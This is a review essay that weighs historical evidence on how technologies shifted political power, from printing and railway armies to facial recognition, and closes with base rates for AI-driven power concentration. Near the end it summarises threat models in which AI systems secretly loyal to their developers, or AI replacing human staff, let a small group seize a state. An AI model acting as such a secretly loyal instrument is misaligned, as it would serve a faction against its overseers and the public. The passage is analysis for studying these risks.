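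England during early industrialisation comes closest to the example. *Crises Averted* describes workers crowding into industrial cities for low-paid and sometimes dangerous jobs. In 1819, at Peterloo, the authorities violently suppressed a mass protest for the vote and better working conditions. More riots followed, but England also passed labour laws, eventually widened the franchise, and avoided a revolution.

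The early Roman Republic escaped in a similar way without any new technology. In 494 BCE, ordinary citizens occupied a hill outside the city in protest against debts, rents and military service. Rome was at war in almost every decade, and its aristocrats needed these people as soldiers and farmers. Over the next two centuries, the aristocrats abolished debt-bondage, distributed land and gave popular assemblies the power to make laws. This is unusually direct evidence that a ruling group will share power when it depends on people who can withhold their labour.

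Hoyer and colleagues chose their four main cases because the outcomes were mild, which makes it hard to establish what prevented disaster. We would also need to know how many states made similar reforms and fell anyway. Some of the escapes were temporary. Rome's conflicts over land and debt returned in the second century BCE and led to the civil wars that ended the Republic. In Russia, another of the four cases, Alexander II's reforms did not save the dynasty from revolution in 1917.

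### The forecast for the 2010s

In February 2010, Turchin published a one-page letter in *Nature* that used the theory to predict growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Ten years later, he and Andrey Korotayev checked the prediction against an international archive of political events. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, Turchin and Korotayev found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply after 2010 in the United States, Britain and several large western European countries. They concluded that the forecast had been right.

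Turchin deserves credit for making his forecast in advance, and the events he predicted did become more common. But he assessed the forecast himself, and a rise in unrest has many possible causes. A stronger test would also have named countries that the theory predicted would stay calm, and checked whether they did. Later descriptions have made the forecast sound more specific than it was. *Crises Averted*, which Turchin co-authored, says he predicted that 2020 would bring "a host of crises" across the Global North.

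The wider literature contains few tests of the theory. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works mainly about it, of which 16 apply it to particular cases and only two set out to test it. One of those two is Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment. In the other, Georgescu examined industrialised societies and identified conditions that limit how well the theory works outside the farming societies for which Goldstone and Turchin developed it. A study of Poland also questioned the theory's formula for elite competition.

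Most of the applications report that the theory fits, without specifying what a poor fit would have looked like. The theory predicts a higher risk of turmoil but not its form or severity, so a palace coup and a civil war can both count as successful predictions. The theory plausibly explains how pressure builds up, but the evidence is too weak to support a numerical forecast for a particular country.

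### The Late Bronze Age crisis

Around 1200 BCE, many cities and palaces in Greece, Anatolia and the Levant burned. The Hittite Empire disappeared, and the trading city of Ugarit never recovered. This is one of the most likely cases of a new technology bringing down a whole group of states, if that has ever happened, because the palace kingdoms relied on chariots and armies were changing how they fought.

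The historian Robert Drews proposed in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) that raiders on foot had learned to defeat chariots with javelins and long slashing swords. Chariot armies were expensive and small, so the kingdoms that depended on them suddenly had little protection against large numbers of cheaply armed men. If Drews was right, a military technology destroyed concentrated power by making rulers' costly weapons obsolete.

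The evidence for this is thin. Drews relied mostly on finds of weapons and on Egyptian pictures of battles, and a burnt palace rarely shows how the attackers fought. Iron weapons cannot have been decisive, since iron came into general use in the region only in the centuries after the destruction. Other researchers point to drought, earthquakes, internal revolts and the breakdown of long-distance trade, and several of these could have happened together.

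The states that survived are a problem for any explanation based on a single cause. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) note in *Navigating polycrisis* that Phoenicia and Egypt survived the climate shift that may have destroyed their neighbours. The same objection applies to explanations based on weapons, because Egypt fought off raiders from the sea, although it lost its territories in the Levant soon afterwards. A supporter of Drews could reply that the survivors adapted their armies faster or faced weaker attacks, but too few kingdoms are well documented to test this. The kingdoms also traded with and fought one another, so their falls were hardly independent.

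No statistical study in this literature shows that the arrival of a new technology made states more likely to collapse. The Seshat regressions on weapons concern the growth of states, and Turchin's account of the chariot period is compatible with Drews's argument but does not test it.

The political consequences are clearer than the causes, at least in Greece, where collapse made power less concentrated. The palaces vanished, along with Linear B, the script they had used to keep track of land, workers and goods. For centuries afterwards, people lived in smaller communities under local leaders who had far fewer resources.

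### Did catastrophe make people more equal?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Scheidel argues that only violent shocks have reduced economic inequality substantially. He identifies four: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform society, state collapse, and deadly epidemics. State collapse reduces inequality because the rich lose more than others, since they depend on the state to protect their property and many get their income from holding office.

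Japan is Walter Scheidel's most striking example of war reducing inequality. The richest 1 per cent's share of reported income fell from 19.9 per cent in 1938 to 6.4 per cent in 1945. Wartime controls, inflation and bombing destroyed much of the income from capital, and reforms under the American occupation helped to keep inequality low. The Black Death made workers scarce, and real wages in England had roughly doubled by the mid-fifteenth century.

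The plague did not have this effect in Egypt, which Hoyer's team contrasts with England because the Egyptian elite responded with repression and did not redistribute wealth. A shortage of workers gives them more bargaining power only if landowners cannot force them to work on the old terms. Critics also point out that taxes, trade unions and wider voting rights did much of the levelling in the twentieth century, including in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars. Scheidel replies that the wars influenced Swedish policy too. That may be true, but if even neutral countries count as evidence for the effect of war, it is hard to find a case that could count against his argument.

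Scheidel makes a good case that great shocks often reduced inequality, but a weaker case that nothing else could reduce it. His argument also depends on military technology. Governments that needed millions of soldiers had reasons to tax the rich and offer benefits to everyone else. He doubts that future wars will have the same effect, because modern armies rely more on advanced equipment and less on mass conscription.

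Inequality can fall without power becoming more widely shared. Communist revolutions in Russia and China took land and businesses from the rich and gave nearly all political authority to a single party. Ruining one elite may not even reduce inequality. In Japan's Jōkyū War of 1221, the military government at Kamakura defeated the retired emperor Go-Toba, confiscated its opponents' estates and gave rights over them to its own followers. Seshat's coders recorded both downward mobility and extermination among the elite, but one privileged group replaced another and the Kamakura government grew stronger.

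### Kemp on inequality and collapse

Luke Kemp, a co-author of the ageing study, goes further than Scheffer's team in blaming inequality for collapse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse over about 5,000 years, he calls societies "Goliaths" if a few people dominate the rest through force and control of resources. He argues that they arose where food such as grain was easy to seize, a small group could monopolise the best weapons, and people could not easily leave.

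Bronze is one of Kemp's main examples of such a weapon. Its ingredients, copper and tin, seldom occur together, so rulers who controlled trade could control the supply. Iron ore is much more common. This difference fits the house-size data, in which iron smelting was associated with smaller wealth gaps. But neither finding shows that cheaper weapons caused states to fall.

In Kemp's account, elites then weaken their own societies. As they take more from everyone else, corruption and infighting increase, ordinary people become poorer, and a war, epidemic or change in the climate causes the state to collapse. He also argues that many people were better off afterwards, because they no longer had to support their rulers. He notes that people in former Roman territory grew taller after the western empire fell.

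Height is useful evidence because it reflects childhood nutrition and disease, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing a government. The population had also fallen and fewer people lived in crowded cities, and either change could have made the survivors healthier. The average height of people who grew up later also excludes those who died in the wars and famines of the collapse.

The claim that inequality causes collapse has mixed support. It fits structural-demographic theory and could explain why states became more fragile over their first two centuries. But Scheffer's data on how long states lasted don't measure inequality. In the house-size data, unequal settlements did not end sooner than others, although a town can outlive the state that governs it. A direct test would compare inequality in many states before they fell with inequality in states of similar age that survived.

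## Studies of single technologies from printing to the internet

Seshat's data come in century-long steps, which are too coarse to show how a printing press changed a town within fifty years, and they end before radio and mobile phones. Economists and political scientists have studied such technologies one at a time, comparing towns, regions or countries over years or decades. The events they study are much better dated than those of ancient history, but most of the studies measure something narrower than the concentration of power, such as town growth, army size, votes or protests.

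### Printing and the distance from Mainz

Johannes Gutenberg developed Europe's first movable-type press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, and books cost about a third of their earlier price. A simple comparison of towns with and without presses would be misleading, because printers looked for towns with plenty of customers, and those towns might have prospered without a press.

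A natural experiment gets around this problem because something unrelated to the outcome decides who gets the technology, much as a lottery would. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) uses a city's distance from Mainz in this way. Casting good type required a particular mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and the first known full account appeared in 1540. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early.

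Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of the towns near Mainz and 20 per cent of the distant ones had a press by 1500, and that over the next century the near towns grew by 30 per cent on average and the distant ones by 22 per cent. The share of towns with a press was 40 percentage points higher near Mainz, and average growth was 8 points higher, so the estimated effect of a press is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 points of growth. This estimate is valid only if distance from Mainz affected growth solely through printing.

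Dittmar found that, among otherwise similar cities, those with early presses grew about 21 per cent more between 1500 and 1600. His estimate based on distance was 78 per cent. The cities with presses had not grown significantly faster in the century before 1500. Ports gained most, which fits Dittmar's explanation that merchants benefited from printed textbooks on arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping. Inland cities with presses had only a small, statistically insignificant advantage.

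Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance can be treated as random assignment here. By 1480 more than 120 cities had presses, so distance can hardly have kept the technology from a town until 1500. Zhao also simulated a region in which distance from one place determined the outcome, then tested distance from an irrelevant place. The irrelevant distance looked statistically significant 94 per cent of the time, because places close to one point tend to be close to others as well.

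The simulation is a severe test because it has a thousand observation points and no random noise, so even a faint correlation counts as significant. Dittmar also tried distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect of printing on growth with any of them. Still, the smaller estimate of 21 per cent is safer because it doesn't depend on distance.

### The Reformation and the Ottoman delay

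The Reformation broke the Catholic Church's religious monopoly in much of Europe, so it is more relevant here than the growth of towns, which is not evidence of wider power-sharing. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) also used distance from Mainz and estimated that an early press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to turn Protestant. The version published in 2014 gives an estimate of at least 29 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain even without Zhao's objection.

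Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, used mechanical clocks instead of distance to predict which towns had presses. Towns with public clocks had craftsmen who could build and repair presses, and these towns were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. The researchers again found that presses helped Protestantism to spread. Using clocks avoids the problem with distance, but a town with skilled metalworkers may have been open to new ideas for other reasons. The pattern may also be mainly German. According to *Reformation and the Book*, book markets elsewhere in Europe worked very differently, and controversial works were harder to publish in some of them.

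If printing did spread the Reformation, it had a mixed effect on the concentration of power. The pope lost authority over millions of people, but Protestant princes took over church lands and the supervision of the clergy, and Henry VIII became head of the Church of England. Power moved from one distant ruler to several closer ones, many of whom had fewer rivals at home than before.

Ottoman rulers are the usual example of a government that blocked printing. They adopted firearms quickly but did not officially support printing in Arabic characters until 1729. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) attribute the difference to each technology's effect on the sultan's revenue. Firearms strengthened the army, but books could weaken the religious authorities, who made people more willing to pay taxes by telling them that the sultan was their legitimate ruler.

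In an invented example, a sultan collects 10 per cent of an output of 1,000, or 100. Printing would raise output to 1,200 but weaken the clergy's support for him, so he could collect only 8 per cent, or 96. He is therefore better off without the press, although his subjects are poorer. Muskets would let him collect 12 per cent of the original output, or 120, so he buys them at once.

The researchers' formula also allows for partial restrictions:

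ruler's revenue = constant × θ × e^(γθ)

Here θ is how much the technology multiplies output, and γ is negative if the technology undermines the ruler. If full use would double output and γ is −0.8, the ruler's revenue is highest at θ = 1.25, so he will permit enough use to raise output by a quarter and forbid the rest. The researchers think European rulers had less reason to restrict the technology because by 1450 they already had sources of legitimacy besides the Church.

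The theory is coherent, but historians disagree about whether the ban it explains took place. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story of a ban to rumours in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers later adopted. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she adds that scholars who no longer believe in the ban still expect that printing would have revolutionised Ottoman society. The empire did have far fewer presses than western Europe in 1700, and Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* links the delay in printing to lower levels of education in the regions the empire ruled. But the shortage of presses could also reflect low demand for printed books. The Ottoman case plausibly illustrates how rulers block a threatening technology, but without firm evidence of a ban it does not test the theory.

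### Railways and mass armies

Before railways, an army's food supplies had to travel by wagon. Armies mostly lived off the land they crossed, and a very large one would have starved. Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they quickly used up the food nearby. Trains removed this limit on army size, and the telegraph let generals command far more men.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the change in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 country-years of war. They compared each country with its own usual level and looked for shifts at three dates: the French Revolution in 1789, the first major military use of railways in 1859, and the arrival of effective cruise missiles around 1970.

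| Shift after | Wartime army | Share of population in the army |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 24,000 fewer (not significant) | 0.3 points higher (not significant) |
| 1859 | 2.03 million more | 2.1 points higher |
| 1970 | 1.17 million fewer | 2.0 points lower |

The French Revolution's idea of a "nation in arms" probably doesn't fully explain the rise of the mass army, although many scholars credit it. France raised about 732,000 men in 1794, twice its previous peak, but its army in 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's largest. The armies of the other great powers show no general jump in size after 1789.

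Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after the researchers controlled for population, income, literacy and democracy. Once they included track length, the increase in army size after 1859 almost disappeared. The increase in the share of the population under arms fell only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and remained statistically significant, so railways probably explain less of it.

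States that wanted big armies might have built more railways, which would reverse the explanation. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting a war tended to take over existing lines, and then built fewer new ones than private companies did elsewhere. They also compared Britain's army with its navy, which could not use trains at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by about 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent. Trench warfare in France must explain some of that gap, but the army's faster growth fits the theory that railways made larger armies possible.

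The evidence on missiles is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when the two world wars are left out.

### What soldiers received in return

Mass armies changed who had to fight. For most of the nineteenth century, a well-off Frenchman could pay a substitute to serve for him. Onorato and colleagues found that longer railway networks were associated with universal conscription, which did not allow substitutes, but not with conscription in general.

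In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed that societies become more equal when a larger share of their people serve in the army, because rulers need their cooperation. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, tested this by comparing changes in top tax rates between countries that fought in the First World War and countries that stayed out. They estimated the effect of fighting as the difference between the two groups' changes. They found that mass mobilisation led to notably more progressive taxes, and that in peacetime neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government did so consistently.

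Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, found the same for two centuries of inheritance taxes. People seem to have demanded that the rich pay more tax when the poor were dying in war. But according to *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited*, which covers 20 developed economies, countries whose factories and buildings were badly damaged in war raised these taxes much less, because they needed investors to rebuild.

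Higher taxes on the rich reduce wealth inequality, but they don't give soldiers control over the government. Sometimes men did gain the vote directly through military service. Italy's 1912 electoral reform gave the vote to men over 21 who had served in the army, even if they could not read. Britain's 1918 reform lowered the voting age to 19 for men who had served in the war, and suspended the vote for most conscientious objectors.

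These cases are not typical. The table compares the dates of universal conscription that Onorato and colleagues compiled with the dates when nearly all men could vote in national elections.

| Country | Universal conscription | Nearly all men could vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 (briefly in 1793–94) | 1848 |
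| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | White men by about 1860 |
| China | 1953 | No competitive national elections since |

The vote followed within five years in two of the nine countries. In four it took roughly 40 to 60 years, and in two the vote came first. Even in Germany, the parliament that men elected after 1871 could not dismiss the government.

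The theory fits the timing better if fighting a mass war mattered more than having conscription laws, because many countries became democracies at the end of the First World War. But defeat, rather than bargaining with soldiers, destroyed the monarchies of Germany and Austria. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden also widened the vote between 1915 and 1921, even though they stayed neutral.

The influence could also run the other way, from democracy to army size. In the regressions, democracies had about 1.3 per cent more of their population in the military than other states did, perhaps because citizens with rights were more willing to fight.

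Rulers also had other ways of winning soldiers' cooperation. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose work appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites with conscript armies provided public goods, took less for themselves and taught people to see themselves as one nation. None of these measures requires an election. Blanton and Fargher found a similar pattern among taxpayers in premodern states.

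### Factories and the vote

The industrial explanation of democracy focuses on workers rather than soldiers. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) argues that industry's effect on democracy depended on the kind of labour it needed. Early factories broke skilled crafts into simple tasks that almost anyone could do. In American manufacturing, the share of skilled workers fell from 39 per cent in 1850 to 23 per cent in 1910. In Britain, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845. Wages were low, and owners opposed universal suffrage because they expected poor voters to seize their property.

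In Boix's account, electric motors and the assembly line changed this. Factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines, and large companies needed clerks and managers. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to fear from a majority, so they could accept democracy.

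This explains why early industrial Britain was not a democracy, unlike a simpler theory linking industry to freedom. The dates fit Boix's argument less well. By his own count, about a fifth of independent states already had competitive elections and votes for all men in 1914, when the moving assembly line was a year old. The number of such states reached 28, or 42 per cent, just after the First World War, before mass production had spread far outside the United States. By 1940 it had fallen to 13, so at least 15 of the 28 had lost their democracy within about two decades, some of them through invasion, while the new methods of production were spreading.

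Germany and the Soviet Union are the hardest cases for both explanations. Both were dictatorships despite having large factories, a literate or rapidly learning workforce and an army of millions. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they can withhold their work. The plebeians of early Rome could do this by walking out of the city together. The Nazis, however, abolished independent trade unions in May 1933 and later used millions of forced labourers from abroad, and in 1940 the Soviet government made it a crime to leave a job without permission.

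Boix accepts that technology does not determine the form of government and that policy also matters. This is sensible but makes the theory harder to test, because one can always explain a dictatorship in an industrial country as a failure of policy.

The military version does not fit the period after 1970 well. Armies shrank, yet the share of states that were democracies rose from between 30 and 40 per cent in the mid-twentieth century to about 60 per cent in the early 2000s. People evidently gained the vote in many countries where the state had no new need of them as soldiers. Forecasts about AI address the separate question of whether people could lose the vote if automation reduced the need for workers too.

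### Radio before and after the Nazis took power

Dictators also had new ways to reach the people they depended on. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues compared places with better and worse radio reception, which depended largely on transmitters and terrain.

From 1929, the Weimar government broadcast political news in its own favour on the radio, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government took over the broadcasts, and by the election of 5 March radio was helping the Nazis. The transmitters, the listeners and the terrain had barely changed, so the obvious explanation for the reversal is the change in who controlled the programmes.

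Radio then helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they backfired where there had been little of it.

The Nazis were already the largest party in parliament when they gained control of radio, and they were using the police and street violence against their opponents. Broadcasting therefore strengthened a takeover that was under way, and the case is not evidence that radio alone could produce one.

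### Mobile phones and facial recognition

Mobile phones let people send messages as well as receive them. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied phone coverage and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. They used lightning as a natural experiment, because frequent strikes damage equipment and raise the cost of running networks, which slows the spread of coverage. They found that phones increased protest, but only during economic downturns. Phones seem to have helped people who already had a grievance learn more about it and coordinate.

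In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined data on the spread of fast mobile internet with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as coverage grew. The effect was absent where the government censored the internet and stronger where it censored only the press and television. People with coverage also became more aware of real corruption.

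Lower approval weakens incumbents but does not necessarily make power less concentrated. In Europe, the votes that governing parties lost went to anti-establishment populist parties, and other opposition parties gained nothing. Some populists in office have done little to strengthen courts and elections, or have tried to weaken them. Protest may not make power less concentrated either, because a government can respond with arrests instead of reform.

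In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the use of facial-recognition AI against unrest in China. They matched records of unrest since the early 2010s with government contracts for the technology and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors. Weather that normally brings more unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more of the technology.

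The companies that won these contracts also developed more new software, both for the government and for commercial customers. The researchers see a loop in which unrest leads to government spending that improves surveillance, and surveillance suppresses unrest. The evidence for each link is reasonably good, but the study covers one country whose government was already firmly in control. It shows that AI can help such a government stay in control, but not that AI can turn a democracy into a dictatorship or that a small group inside the state could use it against the rest.

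### Control and the need for people

Some of these technologies strengthened rulers and others did not, possibly because they differed in who controlled them and how many people had to cooperate for them to work.

| Technology | Who controlled its use | Whose cooperation it needed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in Europe | Many private workshops | Printers and readers | Helped to weaken the Catholic Church |
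| Railway armies | Governments | Millions of soldiers | Higher taxes on the rich, votes in some countries |
| German radio to 1932 | Weimar government | A few broadcasters | Slower growth of Nazi support |
| German radio from 1933 | Nazi government | A few broadcasters | More support for the Nazis |
| Mobile phones and uncensored internet | Mostly private users | Many users | More protest in downturns, less trust in government |
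| Facial recognition in China | Local authorities | Relatively few officials | Less unrest |

Radio provides the best evidence that who controls a technology influences its political effects, because control of radio changed while the number of broadcasters hardly did. Similarly, the same type of mobile network lowered trust in government only where the government did not censor it. Evidence from nationalised oil industries is also consistent with this.

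The decline of the mass army is the closest thing to a test of the other explanation. Governments kept control of their forces but needed fewer soldiers, and democracy spread instead of retreating. This counts against a simple version of the theory but does not refute a more careful one, because the Soviet Union collapsed during the same years and citizens who already had the vote could use it to protect themselves.

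Most of the other cases can't show which feature mattered, because the two explanations predict the same outcome. Chinese authorities control facial recognition and need relatively few people to run it. Phones are in the hands of their users, and a protest needs many users.

Six rows are also too few to rule out chance. Suppose the technology in each row had either strengthened or weakened the people in power. A feature assigned to each row by coin toss would separate the two groups perfectly about one time in 32. If researchers considered ten such features, the chance that at least one fitted every case would be more than one in four. The real outcomes are also not comparable, since they range from church membership to tax rates.

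The most useful additional cases would be technologies that a government controlled alone but could use only with the willing help of millions. Mass armies moved by rail come closest. The nine great powers with universal conscription included Britain, which extended the vote within two years of introducing conscription, and the Soviet Union, where people who refused to serve could be shot.

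## Base rates for AI-driven concentration of power

Conscripts in some countries could bargain with their rulers because the rulers had no other way to fight. Many people who expect AI to concentrate power think rulers will soon stop depending on their people in this way, because AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. They disagree about who would gain and how quickly the change would happen. Most of their arguments lead to one of three scenarios, and each needs a different historical comparison.

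### A small group seizes a state

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could allow a few people, or even one, to take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They think plotters could manage without human helpers if armies and governments replaced their staff with AI systems that obeyed a single leader. Developers might also build systems secretly loyal to themselves, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for their own use.

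In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Ghana as an example of how rulers are currently limited by their need for other people's cooperation. Military rulers there met such widespread discontent that they eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. Davidson says they would have been under less pressure to give way if AI systems could have done the work of the people who wouldn't cooperate.

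He separates military coups from executive coups, in which a leader who already holds office gradually removes the checks on his own power, as happened in Venezuela. An executive coup may be the easiest way to seize power, because a head of state already commands the army and the civil service, and many of the steps can be legal or nearly so. Subordinates who would refuse an openly criminal order may obey an ambiguous one. Courts and elections take months or years to respond, which could be too slow during rapid technical change. Even a company that wanted power might do better to win over the head of state than to build its own force.

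### One country or company outgrows the rest

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes a scenario in which a company gains extreme power without anyone seizing a government. The company automates its own AI research, pulls ahead of its competitors and earns trillions of dollars a year from a temporary monopoly. If the company, or the country that controls it, kept growing faster than everyone else for long enough, it would own almost everything. Hadshar acknowledges many complications that make this less likely. At present no country produces more than about a quarter of the world's output, and no company earns even 1 per cent of it.

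How much a country's share of world output grows because of AI depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and AI raises its growth to 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would produce half of the world's output after about five years and 99 per cent after about 25. At ordinary growth rates of 3 per cent for the country and 2 per cent for the rest of the world, it would need more than a century to reach half. If the rest of the world copied the technology after one year and then grew equally fast, the country's share would stop rising at about 30 per cent.

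In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The industry is very concentrated, but a lead of a few months is too short to compound as it does in the example. The gap between public models may be misleading, though. Hadshar notes that companies already use some models they have not released, and a company that automated its research might extend its lead. A competitor with an equally good model would also need enough chips and electricity to run it on the same scale.

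### Citizens lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that needs no plot and no sudden advance in AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. As AI takes over that work, their need for people weakens. Governments that kept relying on people would fall behind those that automated, so even reluctant leaders would feel pressure to automate.

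Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still make the formal decisions, but they might depend on AI systems to propose, draft and carry out laws. Protest would become less effective if the state no longer needed the protesters' labour and could predict unrest before it grew. In the milder version of the scenario, people remain comfortable but lose their influence. In the extreme version, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

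von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing research on why democracies arose and survived. In this account, elites extended the vote because they needed willing soldiers, tax revenue and educated workers. Democracy then lasted because democracies outperformed autocracies. One estimate in the review is that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent. Large-scale automation could weaken both the original bargain and the later advantage. However, the part of the argument about soldiers rests on weaker evidence than von Knebel suggests, since the vote seldom came soon after universal conscription.

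*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That is a substantial assumption, because if automation threw millions out of work, the unrest might bring down governments or stop companies from building data centres long before people had lost all their leverage.

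### Which past outcome fits which scenario

A base rate is useful only if it counts the right kind of event.

| Scenario | Closest historical outcome | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes a state | Coups and breakdowns of democracy | Every past plotter needed human supporters |
| One country or company outgrows the rest | Growth in the size of states | Several states usually grew at the same time |
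| Citizens lose their leverage | Autocracy where rulers had their own income | Those rulers still needed soldiers and officials |

Wealth inequality and state collapse don't directly match any of the three scenarios. Wealth can become much more unequal while everyone keeps the vote, and the collapse of a state would probably interrupt all three.

### Four military revolutions

The Seshat team describes four revolutions in military technology: bronze weapons, chariots, iron with cavalry, and gunpowder. Larger states followed each of them. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a short record like this into a probability. It assumes at the start that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, then updates on the cases:

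probability next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

All four earlier revolutions produced larger states. If AI is a fifth revolution, it would seem very likely to do so too, with a probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent, by Laplace's rule of succession.

The way these four cases were selected biases the estimate. Scholars call an innovation a revolution partly because of what followed it, so lists of revolutions tend to omit innovations that changed little. Turchin and colleagues mention several "mini revolutions" in the Americas, including the use of spear-throwers in Mexico and elsewhere, and a set of recurved bows, armour and wrist guards that spread through North America from about 700 CE. Neither of these produced an empire of Eurasian size. Counting just these two as failures lowers the probability to 5/8, or 63 per cent. If a full list contained twenty important innovations and only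 the original four led to larger states, the probability would be 5/22, or 23 per cent.

Larger states are also the wrong outcome to count for most of the AI scenarios, because a group can seize power without changing a country's borders. Even for the scenario in which one country outgrows the rest, the relevant outcome is a state stronger than all the others combined, and none of the four revolutions produced one. The British Empire, the largest of the gunpowder era, held about a quarter of the world's land at its peak and always had powerful rivals. With no such state in four cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/6, or 17 per cent.

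So the same four revolutions give 83 per cent or 17 per cent, depending on the question. With only four cases, the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of formula. The 17 per cent comes largely from the rule's starting assumption of a 50 per cent chance. A common alternative, which adds a half to the successes and one to the number of cases, gives 10 per cent.

### Farming regions and the choice of clock

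The 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE are a better sample, because the team chose them by when people farmed and not by what happened afterwards. A macrostate formed before 1500 CE in 77 per cent of them. To turn this share into a rate, we can assume that each region without a macrostate had the same chance, *r*, of getting its first one in any century. Every region had at least 2,000 years, or twenty centuries, so:

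(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.23

This gives an *r* of about 7 per cent a century. But people in many of the regions had farmed for much longer than 2,000 years. If people in the typical region had farmed for 4,000 years, the exponent becomes 40 and *r* falls to 3.6 per cent.

A constant chance doesn't fit the data well. It would mean that macrostates most often appeared in the first few centuries of farming, but they most often appeared about two thousand years after farming began. The chance must have been low at first and risen later, as populations grew and weapons spread. A rate of 4 to 7 per cent a century is therefore an average over very different conditions.

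It is harder to decide what should count as a century. If political change depends on how much time passes, AI has hardly had time to affect anything. If it depends on how much technology changes, a decade of rapid AI progress might be equivalent to a much longer stretch of the farming era. The table shows the chance of the outcome in one decade under different assumptions about how many years of earlier history that decade is equivalent to.

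| One decade of AI progress equals | Rate based on 2,000 years | Rate based on 4,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of the farming era | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 100 years | 7% | 4% |
| 500 years | 31% | 17% |
| 2,000 years | 77% | 52% |

The estimates run from less than 1 per cent to 77 per cent, and we can't determine from the historical data which row to use. The number of years since a technology arrived seems, on its own, to be a poor predictor of when states will grow, since they grew much sooner after cavalry arrived than after farming did. But political institutions won't necessarily speed up as much as the technology does. An army has to buy new equipment, train with it and decide who may command it, and people still do most of that work.

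These figures also estimate the chance that a large state forms, not the chance of a coup or a gradual loss of leverage. They are mainly useful for showing that anyone who applies a rate from ancient history to AI has to choose how to measure time, and that this choice can matter more than all the historical evidence.

### Coups and breakdowns since 1920

Modern data fit the coup scenario better because they record when a democracy ended and who ended it. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019, totaling 5,563 country-years. It found that a country's wealth, excluding income from oil and similar resources, strongly predicted whether its democracy survived. The table gives the paper's estimates for an average democracy in the early twenty-first century and the yearly risk each implies.

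| Income per person | Chance of surviving 20 years | Implied risk of breakdown per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Slightly over one in three | About 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

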